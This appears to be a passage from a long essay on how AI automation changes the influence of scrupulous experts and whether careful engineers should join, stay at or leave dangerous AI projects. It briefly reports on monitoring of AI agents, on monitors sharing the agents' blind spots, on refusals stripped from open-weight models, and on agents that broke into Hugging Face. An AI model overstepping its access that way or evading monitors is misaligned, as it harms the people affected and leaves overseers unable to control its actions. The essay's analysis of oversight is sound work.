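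Anthropic argues that brilliance matters less than it seems, because most progress comes from patient trial and error, and brilliant ideas are years apart. That may be true of a company that already has people to decide which trials are worth running. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that on the more ordinary work of Epoch's staff, such as planning research projects and graphic design, the best models scored 65 per cent on average against the standards Epoch sets for people.

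### Fewer people, but harder to replace

Automation can make the remaining experts more valuable. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 90 of routine work and ten that need expert judgement. If AI does the routine work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 weeks. If half the experts then leave and their part takes twice as long, it takes 29. Their leaving would also add ten weeks without AI, but that would lengthen the project by only 10%, rather than by more than half. A rival that kept all its experts would be well into its next system by the time the depleted project finished.

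The depleted project is still more than three times as fast as the full team was without AI. Refusing to join could therefore greatly affect who wins a race but have little effect on whether anyone builds dangerous AI.

AI also changes how many people a project has to persuade. The earlier project that needed 100 of the 200 qualified people had to persuade half of them. If AI lets ten specialists do the same work, the project needs only one in 20 and can pick the people who object least. Its capability then depends on a few experts, and losing any of them could seriously disrupt the work. But the project no longer has to recruit anyone with average scruples, and it has fewer insiders who might notice and report a problem.

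### Novices with a chatbot

Biological work is harder to automate because somebody has to do it by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI can make up for a novice's lack of tacit knowledge. In summer 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

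Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part is manual technique.

But AI users got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI users succeeded about 1.4 times as often as people without AI, with a plausible range from somewhat less often to 2.6 times as often. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

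The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but much less so about those of late 2026. It also tested beginners working alone, whereas Aum's chemists and Iraq's biologists had some training and years to practise. A model that corrects mistakes might help people like them more than it helps beginners.

### More able without being more careful

AI could make a poorly staffed project more dangerous by restoring the team's ability to succeed before its ability to avoid accidents. In the earlier single-project example, losing the best people lowered the danger from 26 to 21, but only because the team became much less likely to succeed. If AI brings the chance of success back to 80 per cent but does nothing about accidents, the danger rises to 46, because the team is as capable as before the departures but still more careless.

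To get back to 21, AI would have to reduce accidents during development to their original level and cut the chance of a later accident from 30 per cent to under 4, well below the original, well-staffed team's 10 per cent. A shortage of talent holds back dangerous projects partly by keeping careless people from finishing them, and AI may let those people finish.

Oversight already seems to be lagging. Anthropic says that its staff now produce code faster than people can review it, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

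The hypothetical team described earlier had five checkers who tested 50 updates a year to a military system and let through about one dangerous fault in five years. With AI, the builders release 400 updates a year with the same rate of faults, but the checkers can still test only 50. About seven dangerous faults a year now reach soldiers, even though no one has left or become less conscientious. The managers could avoid this by releasing only tested updates, but they would then lose most of the speed gained from AI.

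### Can AI supply the care too?

AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes to its code, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. A reviewer that caught a third of the hypothetical team's faults would reduce them from seven a year to about five. It would have to catch about 97 per cent to restore the old rate of one every five years.

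Machines can at least watch far more than people can. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. IT之家 reported that a second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, and that the 50 or so most serious go to a person. But if the monitors share a blind spot with the agents they watch, adding more monitors won't help, much as four checks at Minot failed together.

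A team also has to act on what a reviewer finds. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested sent their papers to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. A manager who wants to ship can respond to a warning the same way. We also can't tell how well the reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

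If AI allows safety research to be done with fewer resources, weaker teams may benefit from work that others publish. In a sample week in July, safety research used 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but 12 per cent of the portion used by AI-run research. Safety work often needs less computing power than training large models, so these figures understate the effort spent on it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

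Outside experts still catch things that a capable company's own staff and models may miss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A project without its own experts could hire such reviewers, if it gave them access and they agreed to do the work.

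Models can also refuse requests, and when a company trains a model to do so, every customer gets some of that caution, including a project whose own staff would object to nothing. This could partly replace the objections a project loses when scrupulous people stay away, but the replacement is fragile. A customer can ask for "minimal refusal rates" or download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. Models also don't reliably hold back when nobody has told them to, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. And a model's refusal usually reaches only the person who typed the request, who can reword it and try again, whereas an engineer who refuses can warn colleagues or go to a regulator.

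## Should a careful, skilled person refuse, stay or leave?

An engineer who objects to a project can refuse to join it, leave it, or stay and try to make it safer. If the aim is to reduce the danger, the right choice depends on whether someone else would do the work and, if so, who.

### What one person changes

Writers on career choice call this replaceability. The philosopher MacAskill (2014) explains it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* with an imaginary charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If the next-best applicant would have saved nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work, where an engineer who joins a petrochemical company harms the climate only if the company emits more carbon dioxide than it would have with someone else in the job.

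For an AI project, the comparison has to cover technical skill, safety skill and conscience. The well-staffed project in the earlier invented example had an 80 per cent chance of success, a 10 per cent chance of an accident after success, and a danger of 26. If a builder leaves and the next-best hire lowers the chance of success to 79 per cent, the danger falls to 2 + 0.79 × 30 = 25.7. If a safety specialist leaves instead, and the replacement lets the chance of an accident rise to 11 per cent, the danger rises to 2 + 0.8 × 31 = 26.8. So if a builder and a safety specialist have the same objection to the project, it might be best for the builder to leave and the specialist to stay.

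If the builder leaves, a small loss of care could cancel the benefit, as with the Pentagon's change of supplier. A rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of an accident would be enough, and nobody can estimate their own effect that precisely.

The choice also depends on how much the person trusts the project's owner. If their departure lowers the chance of success to 79 per cent and raises the chance of an accident to 11 per cent, the danger rises from 26 to about 26.5. But for someone who expects misuse to do five times as much harm, it falls slightly, from 90 to 89.7.

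### Would somebody else do it anyway?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described an imaginary chemist, George, who badly needs work and can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. MacAskill's subtraction suggests that George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning gives too little weight to George's integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

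George's case is unusual because he knows who will replace him. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes made replacement look that simple. The employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary, or the first choice may be much better than the second. Even if half the harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot. 80,000 Hours also argued that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to do it.

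MacAskill, who helped found 80,000 Hours, became more cautious in his advice. In 2014 he argued that it is often better to take a lucrative but morally controversial job and donate the money than to donate from a lower-paid, harmless one. He counted some jobs with arms companies as controversial. But Todd and MacAskill (2017) concluded in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that pursuing a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

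The adverse-selection argument depends on someone less scrupulous taking the job, which may instead stay empty. If a builder's job stays empty, the project loses the skill without gaining a careless employee, but if a tester's job does, more faults get through. 80,000 Hours adds that a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

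### Staying to steer

Demis Hassabis is the most prominent defender of staying at a company to influence it. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, Google agreed that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the board met only once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away from Google, which responded by raising pay for them and their staff.

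Hassabis concluded that he had been asking for the wrong thing, and that it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be "at the table" when a safety decision came up. He thought a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that principles written years in advance would set the wrong limits.

Turner, who left over the Pentagon deal, replied that an executive trying to influence a company from inside faces the same pressure as a board at critical moments, with less transparency and worse incentives. Executives have shares in the company, friends there, and a self-image that depends on it. Hassabis held a senior position when Google negotiated with the Pentagon, but the contract still contained no binding limits. Turner thinks that if influence from inside failed on an issue this clear, it is unlikely to succeed later.

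That argument is strong for executives and contracts, but it doesn't show that every employee is powerless. The chief executive decides whether to sign a government contract, and has to worry about competitors and the president. An engineer may be able to decide alone whether to repeat a test that gave a strange result. People who say they are staying to influence a project should be able to name decisions they have changed.

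Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Carlsmith took the job despite thinking that the technology Anthropic builds has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks a person can do good even at a company that does harm overall. But an employee usually strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so the particular job has to do enough good to outweigh that harm. One reader replied that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

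Carlsmith also prepared for being wrong. Before starting, Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about most AI topics without the company's approval, explained publicly which of the company's views not to attribute to Carlsmith, and planned to live cheaply enough to afford to leave.

### Do safety staff make a dangerous company look responsible?

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen (2024) argues that people should refuse even safety jobs at the leading AI companies. On this view, safety researchers can't keep up with the models' growing complexity, some of their methods make the models easier to sell, and managers can move them to other work. Their presence also makes the company look responsible, which helps it lobby politicians and recruit idealistic engineers. Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs.

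Some evidence suggests that a reputation for safety helps with recruitment. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, which presented itself as more concerned with safety than OpenAI, had gained most from AI workers' worries about reckless employers. In the invented example, the safety specialist prevents enough accidents to justify staying only if their work and reputation raise the project's chance of success by less than about 2.6 percentage points. Above that, leaving reduces the danger.

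A reader replied to Ellen that someone less skilled and less motivated would take the job, and that the company would still get nearly all the publicity benefit. The reader added that people in an organisation come to share beliefs, so it matters whether anyone there keeps arguing that the work could kill everyone.

Ellen replied that asking what one applicant should do is too narrow. If career advisers and the wider AI safety community stopped endorsing these jobs, the public would learn that the people who know most about the danger don't condone the work. This could lead to restrictions that no single refusal would bring about. But a successful boycott would also remove many safety specialists at once. If their absence raised the chance of an accident in the invented example from 10 to 30 per cent, the boycott would have to cut the chance of success from 80 per cent to below 48 to reduce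 the danger. Ellen's proposal therefore depends on public disapproval slowing the companies a great deal.

Benjamin Hilton, who then worked at 80,000 Hours and now leads alignment work at the UK AI Security Institute, disagreed with Ellen, saying that working at an AI company could be the best step for some people, even in jobs outside safety. The charity's guide, last substantially updated in 2024, is more selective. It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, and advises against jobs whose main effect is to bring very powerful AI sooner. That rules out most jobs at AI companies, including many in sales, fundraising and human resources, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders.

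80,000 Hours also distinguishes between jobs that are useful anywhere and jobs whose usefulness depends on the employer. Protecting a powerful model from thieves is probably useful even at an irresponsible company, whereas improving that company's publicity is not. Job titles can mislead, and the charity has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for work on catastrophic risks, so an applicant should find out what the daily work will be and watch for changes.

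### Staying to raise the alarm

Some employees stay so that they can warn outsiders if something goes badly wrong. The reader who disagreed with Ellen thought engineers who build the models might do this better than safety staff, because they see more of what the company is developing. Managers may also find it easier to dismiss a warning from someone whose whole job is safety.

But a company that fears leaks may tell only its most senior people about the most alarming results. Whistleblowers also usually get only one chance, because managers can then keep them away from sensitive work even where the law forbids firing them. That gives people a reason to wait for conclusive evidence, which may arrive too late or never. The reader told Ellen that nobody had blown the whistle because the models weren't dangerous enough yet. Ellen wanted insiders to report existing wrongdoing, such as the use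 of illegally obtained data, before the companies became too powerful to restrain.

The job may also change a person while they wait. Colleagues mostly believe in the company, and much of the pay may be in shares that reward staying. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep enough savings to quit and to have friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success. In May 2026 its founder, Benjamin Todd, was still stressing the influence of peers and the need to keep questioning one's motives, according to *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It would help to write down in advance what would justify speaking out or leaving, and to give a copy to someone outside the company.

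### Leaving alone or together

One resignation weakens a project only if the person is hard to replace. Joseph Rotblat's departure had little effect on the work at Los Alamos. One person's departure is least likely to make a project careless when that person mainly builds things and others check the work. A tester has more reason to stay, unless managers already ignore the test results, in which case leaving would reduce safety very little.

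A few key people can have more effect by leaving together, partly because they take know-how they built up as a team. Suppose ten leading builders leave the invented project and its chance of success falls from 80 to 65 per cent. The danger falls to 21.5, and the departures still reduce it as long as the chance of an accident stays below about 17 per cent. This assumes the project has no close rival. In a race, a leading team that loses its builders may cut precautions to stay ahead, so a joint exit is safer when the project is trailing or far in front.

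Employees who are hard to replace can force a company to change course by threatening to leave, but the new course may be less careful. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to quit, and Altman regained control and replaced the board. The threat was easy to believe because Altman seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where they could continue their careers. The board they opposed was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its business.

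The effect of leaving also depends on where people go. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. Someone who thinks Anthropic is unusually careful may be glad they did, but their exit added a strong competitor to the race. People who leave together are more likely to slow dangerous work if they move to something else, such as independent testing or government.

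### Leaving in public

Someone who resigns publicly can influence people who might otherwise take the job. Biddle reported that Sofia Liguori, in her resignation letter, urged her DeepMind colleagues to "stay human" when faced with military work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, though that doesn't show that any of them were following her example.

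Marshall's objection to Soares also applies to public exits, which could drive away conscientious testers as well as builders. People who leave can reduce this risk by saying which jobs others should refuse, as Soares did by exempting alignment research. They can also describe specific faults, so that customers and regulators can demand fixes. A vague warning that the work is immoral may deter good applicants without giving anyone a way to make the project safer.

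Turner sees another reason to leave openly. Hassabis and Jeff Dean both signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and both stayed after the Pentagon deal. Turner thinks people in that position should explain how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or quit. If they stay and say nothing, companies and governments will learn that they can ignore the next pledge. This argument is strongest for people who have made a public promise, since outsiders learn very little from an unknown engineer's silence.

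### Refusing only part of the work

An employee can also refuse some tasks and keep doing others. In May 2026 DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise. According to The Next Web, they wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to let individual researchers refuse projects on moral grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that their wider campaign included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Lovely cites a report in The Guardian that strikers would keep making minor updates but avoid significant improvements, so that managers wouldn't notice.

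A strike of this kind could make a project less capable without making it more careless, much as hospital staff can strike while keeping the emergency department open. Builders would stop improving the model while testers kept looking for faults. The strikers would also keep their jobs, so the company would have no vacancies to fill with less scrupulous people.

Secrecy would make the strike less useful. Managers can't respond to a demand if they don't know about it, and if they later discover that engineers have been holding back, they may distrust those engineers' safety warnings too. Refusing openly avoids this but can get people fired. Lovely writes that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Open refusal therefore works better when employees have a union, legal protection or skills that the company badly needs. Lovely expects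 such skills to lose their value once AI can do the companies' research.

In some work, building and testing are also hard to separate. The engineer who adapts a model to choose targets may also be the person who finds out when it chooses wrongly, so refusing to adapt it could remove a tester as well as a builder. And someone who believes the system will be used for murder may not want to help it work reliably. When people refuse to build but are still willing to test, the main risk is that managers will skip testing to make up for lost time, so selective refusal is safest where testers can block a release themselves.
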